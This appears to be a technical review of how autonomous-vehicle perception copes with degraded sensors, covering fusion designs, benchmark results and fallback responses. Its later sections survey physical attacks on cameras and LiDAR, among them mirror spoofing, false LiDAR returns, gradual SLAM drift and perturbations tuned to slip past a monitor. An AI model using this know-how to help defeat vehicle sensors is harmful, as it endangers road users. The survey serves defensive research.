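*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) points out that fusing data from a corrupted sensor and an intact one can give a worse result than using the intact sensor alone. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from tests of models that give every LiDAR point a class, such as "car" or "road", and separate one car from the next. The table gives panoptic quality, which scores both tasks together from 0 to 100.

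| Model | LiDAR-only version | Camera and LiDAR | Camera lost | Camera lost, compared with LiDAR-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | −5.0 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | −4.2 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | −4.6 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | −1.2 |

LCPS gains 6.4 points from working cameras and loses 4.2 when they fail, so cameras would raise its average accuracy unless they failed more than about 60% of the time. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of safety because the loss comes when the car has less information.

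All four models' training had included missing cameras, so such training alone did not solve the problem. In a second test, Mohan and colleagues retrained the models on daytime scenes and tested them on 15 real night scenes. The three older fusion models scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their LiDAR-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. This test was smaller than the first because the night scenes lacked four of the object classes.

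UP-Fuse reduces the influence of bad images in three steps:

1. During training, software alters each image, for example by darkening or blanking it, and measures how far the features move from their original values. This distance is d.
2. A small network learns to estimate d from the altered features alone.
3. In use, the model multiplies the camera features by exp(−d) before adding them to the LiDAR features.

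The camera features keep 90% of their strength when d = 0.1 and 5% when d = 3. The estimates were most accurate for a lost camera, with a correlation of 0.96 to the true distance, compared with 0.73 in fog. UP-Fuse also handled calibration drift better than IAL, losing 4.4 points rather than 8.3 when the camera and LiDAR were misaligned by 5 degrees. But it always passes on the LiDAR features at full strength, so it offers no similar protection against a faulty LiDAR.

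### Switching sensors off during training

Sensor dropout hides all the data from one sensor in randomly chosen training examples. A common setup keeps data from both sensors in half of the examples, only the camera data in a quarter and only the LiDAR data in a quarter. Without sensor dropout, a network tends to rely on LiDAR, which gives accurate distances, and learns too little from the images.

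Dropout can lower accuracy in some conditions when one set of filters has to handle all of them. It raised BEVFusion's mAP without LiDAR from 0.0 to 12.1, but lowered it from 66.9 to 56.1 with both sensors and from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras.

Hao and colleagues tested dropout on MapTR and a second mapping model, HIMap. Besides dropout, their method, RoboMap, blanks out a grid of squares in the training images, deletes some LiDAR points, and adds a fusion module that lets the camera and LiDAR features draw on each other. Of their 13 corruptions, two affect only the cameras, two affect only the LiDAR, and nine affect both. The table gives the share of its accuracy on clean data that each version retained.

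| Corruption | MapTR | MapTR, dropout | MapTR, RoboMap | HIMap | HIMap, dropout | HIMap, RoboMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cameras | 79% | 82% | 93% | 63% | 87% | 93% |
| Lost cameras and LiDAR interference | 58% | 64% | 79% | 54% | 77% | 83% |
| Sensors misaligned in space | 69% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 72% | 72% |
| Sensors misaligned in time | 77% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Snow | 20% | 21% | 24% | 24% | 27% | 30% |
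| Average of all 13 | 70% | 70% | 79% | 68% | 77% | 82% |

Dropout alone helped HIMap a lot but barely helped MapTR. It made both models more sensitive to misalignment, perhaps because it trains a model to handle missing sensors, whereas a misaligned sensor still supplies data that look normal. RoboMap also raised the scores on clean data, from 62.5 to 71.5 for MapTR and from 74.3 to 77.0 for HIMap. Both models were therefore more accurate in absolute terms under every corruption, except for HIMap under spatial misalignment. However, both lost at least 70% of their accuracy in snow.

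### Learned gates

A gate is a part of the network that adjusts the strength of features according to the input. Grace-BEV, the method proposed in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, adds gates to detectors such as BEVFusion:

1. Two "experts" place the camera features on the bird's-eye-view map. Expert A uses LiDAR distances to do this, and expert B uses only the images.
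2. A router computes a number α between 0 and 1 from the average and maximum of the LiDAR features. The camera map is then α · A + (1 − α) · B.
3. A second gate multiplies every value in the combined camera and LiDAR maps by its own number between 0 and 1.
4. Training begins with expert B alone, so that the model has a working camera-only path. The router and second gate then train with sensor dropout, before the whole detector trains together.

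The table gives mAP from the same set of tests. CMT is an earlier detector that also trains with dropout. MoME, described below, uses separate experts.

| Detector | Nothing missing | LiDAR lost | LiDAR limited to 120 degrees | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 63.6 |
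| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 48.6 | 61.4 |

Grace-BEV also raised the scores of two other detectors without LiDAR, from 0.0 to 34.2 and 34.7, and it adds almost no computing time. But when LiDAR is missing, it is limited by what the cameras provide. The camera-only detector used at the start of training scored 32.6, almost the same as Grace-BEV's 32.8 without LiDAR. CMT and MoME scored higher without LiDAR, but they have about twice as many parameters.

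Training adjusts α only to improve detection, so its value does not measure the LiDAR's health. It averaged 0.81 on clean data and still 0.49 when the LiDAR was completely missing. A simple rule that set α from the density of LiDAR points did nearly as well as the learned router, averaging 45.1 mAP over five kinds of failure, compared with 48.9 for the router and 35.5 for a fixed α of 0.5. The rule would be much easier for a safety engineer to check.

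Grace-BEV also kept a higher mAP than BEVFusion when one sensor's data arrived one, two or three frames late, though the paper plots this result without giving numbers. The router probably contributed little to this advantage. A late LiDAR scan has the same averages and maxima as one that arrives on time, so only the second gate, which receives data from both sensors, could respond to the mismatch.

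### Separate experts for each sensor

A more thorough way to protect a working sensor's data from a faulty sensor is to keep the two sensors' data separate. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MoME, which has one expert for camera features, one for LiDAR features and one for both. The detector starts with a list of candidate objects, each with a rough position. For each candidate, a router examines the sensor features around that position and picks one expert. If mud blocks the left side of a LiDAR, the router can send candidates on the left to the camera expert and the rest to the joint expert.

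Park and colleagues first train the experts on complete data. They then freeze the experts and train the router on a mix of examples: a third are missing LiDAR data, a third are missing camera data, and the rest are complete.

The system needs the router because the experts' confidence scores are not comparable. When Park and colleagues ran all three experts and kept the most confident result, mAP on clean data was 33.4, compared with 71.2 for the complete system.

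The router responded strongly to missing sensors but little to degraded ones. It sent 92% of candidates to the camera expert when the LiDAR was missing and all of them to the LiDAR expert when the cameras were missing. With simulated mud on the cameras, it still sent 81% to the joint expert. In fog, rain and darkness it sent 99% there, compared with 94% on clean data. Using the joint expert may be reasonable when a degraded image still contains useful information, and MoME scored slightly higher than CMT in fog (67.9 against 66.3). But the router was trained only on complete sensor loss, so there is little reason to expect it to detect when a foggy image does more harm than good.

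These designs require retraining at least part of the detector. The feature repair method by Thai and colleagues keeps the detector frozen, but it cannot replace a missing sensor.

### Reconstructing one sensor's features from another's

A network can also learn to fill in the missing features. During training, it predicts a scene's hidden LiDAR features from the camera features, and its predictions are compared with the originals. If the LiDAR later fails, the detector uses the predicted features instead. Mohan describes a 3D detector pretrained this way.

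Reconstructing the missing sensor's features gives the detector the kind of input it was trained on, which can prevent a collapse like BEVFusion's. But the reconstruction adds no new measurement. Suppose a camera estimates a distance with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and a network derives an artificial LiDAR distance from the same image. Treating the two as independent would wrongly give a combined standard deviation of 10 / √2 = 7.1 metres. Software therefore has to mark reconstructed features as such, or the car will underestimate its uncertainty just when it has lost a sensor.

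### Variance-guided fusion in simulated driving

Better detection does not guarantee better driving, because a small error can push a car off its path and change everything its sensors record next. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested fusion in a closed loop, in which a simulated car acts on its own output. Their method works as follows:

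1. A program adds faults such as mud, glare or a blocked LiDAR sector to the training data. It records the damage to each pixel in a mask M, from 0 for none to 1 for complete.
2. For each sensor, a network learns to predict a variance V, with a target of V_clean · exp(αM). For most outputs α is 3, so the variance of a destroyed pixel should be e³, or about 20, times its normal value.
3. A local gate multiplies the features at each place by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned constant.
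4. Software divides trust between the two sensors according to their variances, but gives each at least 15%.
5. Another network plans the car's path from the weighted features.

This follows the idea of inverse-variance weighting but not its formula. If η were 0.2, a rise in V from 1 to 20 would cut the local gate from 0.82 to 0.02, a much sharper drop than the factor of 20 under inverse-variance weighting.

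The test used 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA driving simulator, with a fault lasting the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every collision or traffic violation. All models used the same basic networks and training data. TransFuser combines the sensor data using attention, without estimating whether the data are reliable.

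| Faulty sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | Variance-guided fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Variance-guided fusion scored highest in all three cases, by more than the usual spread of 5 to 7 points between runs. Its driving was still far from safe. With a faulty camera, it completed 91% of each route on average, but violations and collisions roughly halved its score. Models with only one sensor scored 18.4 and 16.8, apparently when that sensor was faulty. The experiment did not test a model using only the working sensor, so it does not show whether fusion was better than switching off the faulty one.

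The variance estimates also responded much less to some kinds of damage than to others, rising to 37.5 times the normal value when the camera signal disappeared but only to 1.1 times when its colours shifted. When both sensors were damaged, the method reduced the LiDAR's influence and increased the camera's, because the LiDAR variances rise more steeply for similar damage. Comparing two sensors fairly requires uncertainty estimates on the same scale.

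### Dirty cameras alongside LiDAR and radar

Fusion can reduce the effect of dirt even without a reliability estimate. In *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025) added blurred patches, shaped like real lens soiling, to nuScenes images. They then measured how well SimpleBEV marked vehicles on a bird's-eye-view map, using intersection over union (IoU) on a scale of 0 to 100.

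| Sensors | Clean cameras | Soiled cameras | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| Cameras and radar | 55.7 | 43.1 | 22.6% |
| Cameras and LiDAR | 60.8 | 50.3 | 17.3% |
| All three | 64.5 | 54.5 | 15.5% |

With LiDAR, the model did better with dirty cameras than the camera-only model did with clean ones. But the fall in percentage loss exaggerates how much the added sensors protect the model, because clean scores rise as sensors are added. The absolute loss shrank only from 13.1 points to 10.0. Testing LiDAR and radar without cameras would show whether the dirty images were still helping.

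### Stored views of the road

A car can also use images recorded before its cameras got dirty. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gives a driving model Google Street View images of the road ahead. The images come from points 5 metres apart, and a network converts each image into a list of numbers in advance. The lists for 6.5 square kilometres take up 939 megabytes.

While driving, the software finds the car's lane on a map and follows the intended route, retrieving 20 stored views that cover about 100 metres. The driving model combines them with its current internal state S:

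S′ = S + G · S̃

Here S̃ is the information drawn from memory, and G is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how well S and S̃ agree. The memory also contains learned values that are the same everywhere, which the model can use when the retrieved views don't fit the scene.

Yeon and colleagues tested the method on recorded scenes and artificial variations of them, and gave it a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. They laid transparent pictures of dirt over the camera images.

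| Camera condition | Without stored views | With stored views |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud lowered the original model's score by 53.2% and the score of the model with stored views by 32.5%. A stored view can show a stop sign or a bend hidden by the mud, but not a pedestrian who is crossing now, so it supplements the other sensors without replacing them.

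Stored views can also be wrong. When Yeon and colleagues supplied views from 500 metres away, the model put 97% of its attention on the general values, up from 29%, and scored 45.3. Without those values it scored 38.5, below the original model's 44.9. But a view from another street is easier to reject than an old view of the right street that predates a new stop sign. The cameras in this test were also clean. With mud on the lens, the model would have less current information for detecting the error.

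### Several kinds of sensor or cameras alone

Car companies disagree about how many kinds of sensor a self-driving car needs. Waymo uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. Supporters of the camera approach argue that signs, signals and lane markings are designed for human eyes, and that people drive without LiDAR. Cameras are also cheap. With one kind of sensor, engineers avoid aligning different sensors in space and time, and can devote all their training data and computing power to images.

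Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that extra sensors add ambiguity, because a car must choose which sensor to rely on when its radar or LiDAR disagrees with its cameras. Acting on a radar's ghost target may cause needless hard braking, which can be dangerous, and ignoring a real object may cause a crash. The experiments by Mohan and colleagues support part of this argument, since three fusion models did worse with a failed camera than their LiDAR-only versions did.

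However, removing a sensor eliminates the disagreement but can leave the error in place. In the earlier example, a car with only the blinded camera would have a 20-metre error and no conflicting measurement to reveal it. Adding the LiDAR reduced the error to 10 metres with equal weighting and to 0.2 metres with accurate weighting. The ambiguity argument is strong against fusion with fixed weights, but much weaker against fusion that estimates which sensor is unreliable. UP-Fuse, for example, cut the penalty for a failed camera to 1.2 points.

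Combining sensors also helped in real rain and darkness. On the rainy scenes in nuScenes, Park and colleagues report an mAP of 44.0 for BEVFormer, which uses cameras, 59.2 for CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR, and 72.2 for MoME, which combines both. At night the scores were 21.2, 35.4 and 43.0. BEVFormer is an older research model trained on little data by industry standards, so these figures can't predict how well a carmaker's camera system would do.

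A camera-only car can be safe in fog if it detects that visibility is poor and slows down or stops. Extra sensors let a car keep driving in more conditions and give it another way of detecting that a camera has failed. A central question in the US investigation of Tesla's crashes is whether a camera-only system detects poor visibility in time.

### Failures that affect every sensor

Redundant sensors help most when they fail independently. If a camera and a LiDAR are each blind 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are blind at the same time only 0.01% of the time. If heavy snow blinds both 0.5% of the time, they are blind together at least 50 times as often, however reliable each sensor is otherwise. A fault in a shared power supply, clock or computer can also make both fail together.

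Shared errors also undermine inverse-variance weighting. For two sensors with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard deviation of the average is

σ · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two sensors' errors each have a standard deviation of σ = 1 metre and a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the average of their readings has a standard deviation of 0.97 metres, so the second sensor barely reduces the error. Software that assumes the errors are independent would report 0.71 metres.

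In the Grace-BEV tests, heavy simulated snow made a fusion model perform worse than a LiDAR-only one. In clear conditions, the fusion model, BEVFusion, scored 66.9 and the LiDAR-only model, CenterPoint, scored 56.3. At the fourth of five snow severities, BEVFusion fell to 7.0 and CenterPoint to 11.9. Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion's score to 12.1, about the same as LiDAR alone. At the fifth severity, every detector scored below 3. *MambaFusion* (2026), another fusion method, scored 1.9 points lower than RoboFusion in snow, which the paper attributes to both sensors being degraded at once.

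Radar can help in fog, which hardly affects it while its cover stays dry. Different kinds of sensor therefore offer better protection than several copies of one kind. If mud covers the lens of one camera out of six, the other five can compensate, but darkness affects all six.

Comparing sensors does not reveal a failure they share. If neither the camera nor the LiDAR detects a stopped car in heavy snow, both show an empty road. Dividing trust between them doesn't help either, because the shares always add up to 1, even when both sensors are useless. The system also needs an absolute measure of how much it can detect. Tao and colleagues' model provides one by estimating the uncertainty of the whole planned path. This uncertainty rises when both sensors are badly degraded and could prompt the car to slow down. An attacker who targets several sensors at once can also make them falsely agree.

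## Deliberate corruption of sensor data

Unlike natural corruption such as snow, an attack can be tailored to a particular detector. An attacker can search for the corruption that the detector handles worst, and search again after engineers add a defence. A detector can therefore have a high average score on a corruption benchmark and still be vulnerable to attack.

Suppose one noise pattern in a million makes a detector miss a pedestrian. A test with 10,000 random patterns has a 1% chance of including such a pattern, and random noise on the road will hardly ever make the detector fail. An attacker who finds such a pattern can make it fail every time.

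### Worst-case perturbations

The standard formula for the worst case is

max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the image, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and ℓ is large when the model is wrong. The attacker changes pixel i by δ_i, but never by more than ε. The exact maximum is usually too hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and usually finds a stronger attack.

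These changes can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. Suppose a detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight of +0.00001 or −0.00001 and adds up the results to get a score for "pedestrian". A 1,280 by 800 image has 1,024,000 pixels. If each pixel changes by 2 brightness levels at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by 0.00002 × √1,024,000 ≈ 0.02. If every change lowers the score, it falls by 0.00002 × 1,024,000 ≈ 20, about a thousand times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in much the same way.

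Attackers in the physical world can rarely control every pixel, so most physical attacks make a large change to a small part of the scene, such as a printed patch on a sign. Designers optimise the patch over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it stays effective as a car approaches.

### Attacks on cameras and LiDAR

Two surveys share the short title *SoK*, for "systematization of knowledge". The first (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. The table summarises the main kinds of attack on cameras and LiDAR.

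| Attack | What enters the sensor | What the model may report | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on a sign, vehicle or road | A pattern designed to mislead the network | A wrong sign, a missing object or a shifted lane | Break a traffic rule, collide or leave the road |
| Mark on the lens | A blurred spot in every frame | A wrong sign | Break a traffic rule |
| Light aimed at a camera | Glare, stripes or a projected shape | A false object, a wrong distance or a wrong traffic light | Brake needlessly or run a red light |
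| False LiDAR returns | Laser pulses that imitate echoes | A false obstacle or a wrong position for the car itself | Brake or leave its lane |
| Removed LiDAR returns | Pulses that mask the real echoes | An empty road | Collide |
| Mirror | The LiDAR's own pulses by a different route | A false obstacle or an empty road | Brake or collide |
| Electromagnetic interference | Unwanted signals in the sensor's circuits | False, missing or no data | Brake or collide |

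An attacker needs access to the car to mark its camera lens, but the mark can then affect the image of every sign the car passes. A small translucent mark appears as a blurred spot, as dirt does, but the attacker can choose its colour and position to cause a particular error.

LiDAR is vulnerable because its receiver may accept any pulse of the right wavelength that arrives at the right time. In a jamming attack, the attacker floods the receiver with pulses that hide the real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise from which software cannot recover the scene.

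False LiDAR returns can also mislead the software that locates the car. This software often uses simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which compares each new scan with earlier ones. In real-world experiments, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular SLAM programs. Such attacks often failed in cities and buildings, where scans contain many distinctive shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them much more successful there by changing the false points over time.

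Electromagnetic interference needs less precise aim than a laser, but the attacker has to be close. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested it on a LiDAR on a car moving at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The attack hid objects in 167 of 200 cases (83.5%) from within 4 metres. The interference can also add false points or switch a LiDAR off. Radio signals can add or hide objects in radar data, and sound can shake a camera's stabiliser and blur its images.

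### Mirrors beside the road

A mirror can corrupt LiDAR data without any electronics. The sensor's software places each point in the direction in which the pulse left, which is correct only if the pulse travels in a straight line. If the pulse hits a mirror 6 metres away, then a wall 5 metres from the mirror, and returns by the same route, the software records a point 11 metres away, apparently behind the mirror.

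In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested mirrors that cost about 60 dollars in total. To hide a traffic cone 4 metres ahead of a parked car, they stood a mirror of 60 by 40 centimetres between the two. They made two ten-second recordings at each of four mirror angles. The cone disappeared from the point cloud in every configuration. The driving software, Autoware, marked the cone's position as free space because the redirected pulses had produced points that looked like ordinary ground.

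To create a false object, the researchers placed two, four or six mirror tiles, each 30 centimetres square, near a junction. The car approached at 8 kilometres an hour. False points appeared in all trials, and larger mirrors produced denser clusters. With two tiles, Autoware reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, which rose to 74% with six.

Yahia and colleagues then let Autoware drive the car towards the six-tile mirror. In every successful attack, the car stopped for the false obstacle. Depending on the mirror's angle, it stopped before the turn, during it, or abruptly when the obstacle appeared a few metres away. The main results do not include a success rate per trial, so they do not show how reliably the attack works.

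In simulations with other traffic in CARLA, the attacked car made an emergency stop in all three mirror configurations reported, and a following car hit it from behind. In one example, the attacked car slowed from over 25 kilometres an hour to zero in about a second. The collisions also depended on the simple program that drove the following car, and a more cautious program might have kept enough distance to avoid them.

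The evidence for false obstacles is stronger than the evidence for collisions with hidden ones. Autoware did not drive the car towards the hidden cone, so the test showed an error in its map but not how the car would respond to it. The main detector, CenterPoint, used only LiDAR data. Repeating the experiment with camera-LiDAR fusion would show whether images of the cone and the empty junction could correct both errors.

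### A false object in two sensors

An attacker might get past sensor fusion by adding the same fake object to both the camera and LiDAR data. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this by editing 400 scenes from KITTI. They inserted a car or pedestrian into each camera image and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. They then ran a detector based on PointPillars on the combined data.

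An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right class in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 342 of the 400 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars (176 of 200) and 83% for pedestrians (166 of 200). The average confidence in the successful cases was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

This result is weak evidence of how easily someone could carry out the attack on a road, because the simulation assumed that the attacker could produce convincing data in both sensors. In practice, the false image and points would have to arrive within the same fusion cycle and stay aligned as the car moved. Khan and Hasan propose projecting the image in infrared light so that people cannot see it, but many car cameras have filters that block most infrared light.

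It is also unclear how much the camera part contributed. PointPillars was designed for LiDAR data, and a realistic cluster of points might have been enough by itself. Khan and Hasan report no tests with only false points, only false images, or a mismatch between the two. If the success rate fell sharply without the false image, that would be good evidence that agreement between the sensors caused the detections.

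### From one model to a whole vehicle

Researchers have tested few of these attacks under realistic conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system with sensor fusion. The second survey, *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), covers 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles. Only 15 of these studies included real-world tests, and only 7 investigated attacks on fusion systems.

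Of the 48 studies, 15 tested attacks in the real world, though some of these may have used a single sensor rather than a complete vehicle. The other 33 relied on recordings or simulation. Some simulations run full driving software, such as Baidu's Apollo, so some of the 33 may have attacked more than a single model.

An attack that fools one model may not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. Tracking software can keep an object in memory for a few frames after the detector loses it.

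*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that existing attacks worked every time against some functions of certain commercial sign recognition systems, but succeeded much less often overall than expected. One likely reason is spatial memorisation, where the system remembers a sign and its location after detecting it.

Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, and the car receives 20 frames as it approaches. If the errors are independent and one detection is enough for the system to remember the sign, the attack has a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of hiding it throughout. But memory also makes false signs easier to create. A false sign that the system detects in 10% of frames has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of entering the memory over the same 20 frames.

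The rest of the driving software can also block an attack. Apollo uses its neural network to predict another car's path only in some situations, such as when the car is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo may make no prediction at all for an object that is barely moving. An attack on the prediction network would have no effect when Apollo does not use that network.

Tests of a single model can underestimate an attack because the model's errors can disrupt the programs that use its output. In a simulation with nuScenes data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking program discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the next program to predict where the car would go. In another test, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data made BEVFusion miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

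Tests therefore have to include the car's response and what its sensors record next. *AD²* (2026) argues that recorded drives are not enough for this and compares driving systems with and without attacks in a closed-loop simulation.

### Adversarial training and certified defences

Adversarial training adds worst-case examples to a model's training data, much as Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained a model on difficult generated snow and rain. For each image, software searches for a harmful perturbation δ, then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the right answer despite the perturbation. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual.

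Adversarial training often makes a model more robust to perturbations like those in training, but the model may still fail on larger or different ones. It can also lose accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the search used in training may have missed the worst perturbation, and an attacker with a better search may find it.

Certified defences provide a mathematical guarantee within stated limits. One design for image classifiers works as follows:

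1. Software divides the image into overlapping vertical strips.
2. A network classifies each strip separately, and each result counts as one vote.
3. A patch can change only the votes of strips that it touches.
4. If the winning class leads by more than twice that number of votes, no patch of that width can change the result.

The factor of two is necessary because each changed vote can move from the winner to its rival, which narrows the gap by two. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel strip starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, for 224 strips in total. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. If the vote is 170 for "stop sign" and 54 for "speed limit", the patch can at worst change it to 120 against 104, so the answer is certified. If the vote is 157 to 67, the patch could change it to 107 against 117, so there is no guarantee.

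The proof holds for every possible pattern on the patch, but it covers only one patch up to the chosen width. It guarantees that the answer will stay the same, though that answer may still be wrong. Narrow strips contain less information than the whole image, so the classifier may be less accurate. A patch of the permitted size could completely hide a distant sign, which may be only 20 pixels wide. The proof does not apply to glare across the whole image or to false LiDAR points. Researchers have developed other certificates for models that combine sensors, but Zhang and colleagues note that many defences for AI models have no certificate.

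### Checks of physics, time and other sensors

Plausibility checks look for physically impossible or very unlikely data. For example, a solid object blocks a LiDAR's pulses, so there should be few or no points directly behind it. A false cluster of points fails this check if the LiDAR also detects the road behind it. A false object created by a mirror could pass, because the mirror blocks the LiDAR's view of whatever is really there.

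Checking that sensor data agree over time can reveal an attack that works only briefly or moves an object in an impossible way. Nagata and colleagues use the car's inertial sensors to check its LiDAR position, and report that this accurately detects false LiDAR returns and reduces the position error. Suppose the LiDAR position moves 4.2 metres sideways in one second. A car with no initial sideways speed would need to accelerate at 8.4 metres per second squared to move that far, which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. If the inertial sensors record almost no sideways acceleration, the LiDAR position must be wrong.

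A slow attack is harder to detect. If the false position moves by only 10 centimetres a second, it takes 42 seconds to reach 4.2 metres. In that time, an uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 42² = 8.8 metres, which is larger than the false shift. Attackers already use this approach against satellite positioning. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that begin with small errors and increase them gradually to avoid detection.

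Comparing sensors can reveal an object that only one of them detects, but such a disagreement does not prove an attack. At night, a camera may miss a real pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects clearly. Software that discarded every LiDAR object without a matching camera detection would endanger that pedestrian. Yahia and colleagues suggest lowering confidence in the disputed object or slowing down until new data resolve the conflict.

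They also tried adding a thermal camera. The mirror appeared cooler than the road, and the false car had no heat signature of its own. This is useful independent evidence, but the demonstration took place in clear, dry weather. Hot days can reduce the temperature contrast, and a low-resolution thermal camera may miss a small or distant mirror. Dirt and rain can also cover the lens.

### Changing the sensor

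LiDAR makers can make real pulses harder to imitate by varying their timing or giving them a "fingerprint" that the receiver checks for. Suppose a LiDAR gives each pulse one of 16 fingerprints at random. An attacker who has to guess will be right once in 16 times, so about 12 of 200 false points will pass. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a chip designed to use only echoes of its own laser, and notes that adaptive attacks still work against LiDARs that rely on timing fingerprints.

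An attacker may still be able to cause missing data even if the system recognises false pulses, because those pulses can drown out real echoes. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform, the record of returning light from which the sensor normally extracts its points. This record may still contain traces of real echoes.

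Fingerprints cannot stop a mirror attack, because a mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulses. Yahia and colleagues suggest identifying mirror-like surfaces by analysing the strength and width of each pulse, but they have not tested this. Wet roads, windows and polished cars are also mirror-like, so the detector would need to distinguish an attacker's mirror from these ordinary surfaces.

### Why a dirt or fog monitor may miss an attack

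Monitors for dirt and fog detect the effects of natural degradation, such as blur, low contrast or echoes close to the sensor. A printed patch on a sign may cause none of these. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels in an image of 1,280 by 800 covers 0.35% of the image and can change its average brightness by at most 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 255. A monitor that checks the brightness, colour and edges of the whole image would probably miss the patch.

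An attack can also fill a gap in the data with plausible points. A LiDAR blocked by mud may return no distant points in some directions, which a monitor can detect as a gap. The mirror that hid the traffic cone filled the gap with points that looked like road. Yahia and colleagues argue a monitor that looks for gaps would probably miss this, although they did not test one.

An attacker who knows how the monitor works can include it in the search:

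max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y), with s(x + δ) ≤ t

An attacker can limit the search for perturbations to those that score at or below the monitor's alarm threshold. Engineers therefore need to test a monitor against attacks designed to evade it. A low miss rate on natural dirt or fog is not evidence that the monitor will detect these attacks.

### Attacks that trigger a needless stop

An attacker may want the monitor to raise an alarm. If a car stops whenever its camera is unreliable, a bright light could halt it. A sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, and repeated stops could block a junction or keep a delivery vehicle from moving. Some attacks do not need to corrupt the sensor data. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which real objects placed at chosen locations made planning software brake or take a detour unnecessarily.

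Waiting longer before stopping makes this kind of attack harder but increases the danger from real failures. If a car stops after three rejected frames at ten frames a second, an attacker has to blind its camera for only about 0.3 seconds. Requiring 20 rejected frames raises this to 2 seconds. But if the camera has really failed, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in those 2 seconds without usable images.

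## Slowing, reducing functions and stopping after degradation

A car can respond to degraded or missing sensor data in several ways. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Example | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and continue | The car washes mud off a camera | The cleaning system, and other sensors that cover the same view in the meantime |
| Slow down | Fog halves the LiDAR's range | The brakes, and a reliable estimate of how far away the car can detect objects |
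| Drop a function | The car stops changing lanes after a rear radar fails | A monitor that identifies the failed sensor, and every sensor that the remaining functions need |
| Leave the ODD in a planned way | A robotaxi returns to its depot before a storm | Normal driving until the car has arrived, and a warning that comes early enough |
| Hand over control | The driver takes the wheel | A driver who is ready, and enough sensing to keep driving until then |
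| Stop | A car loses its LiDAR and front cameras | Brakes, steering, power, and enough information to choose a place to stop |

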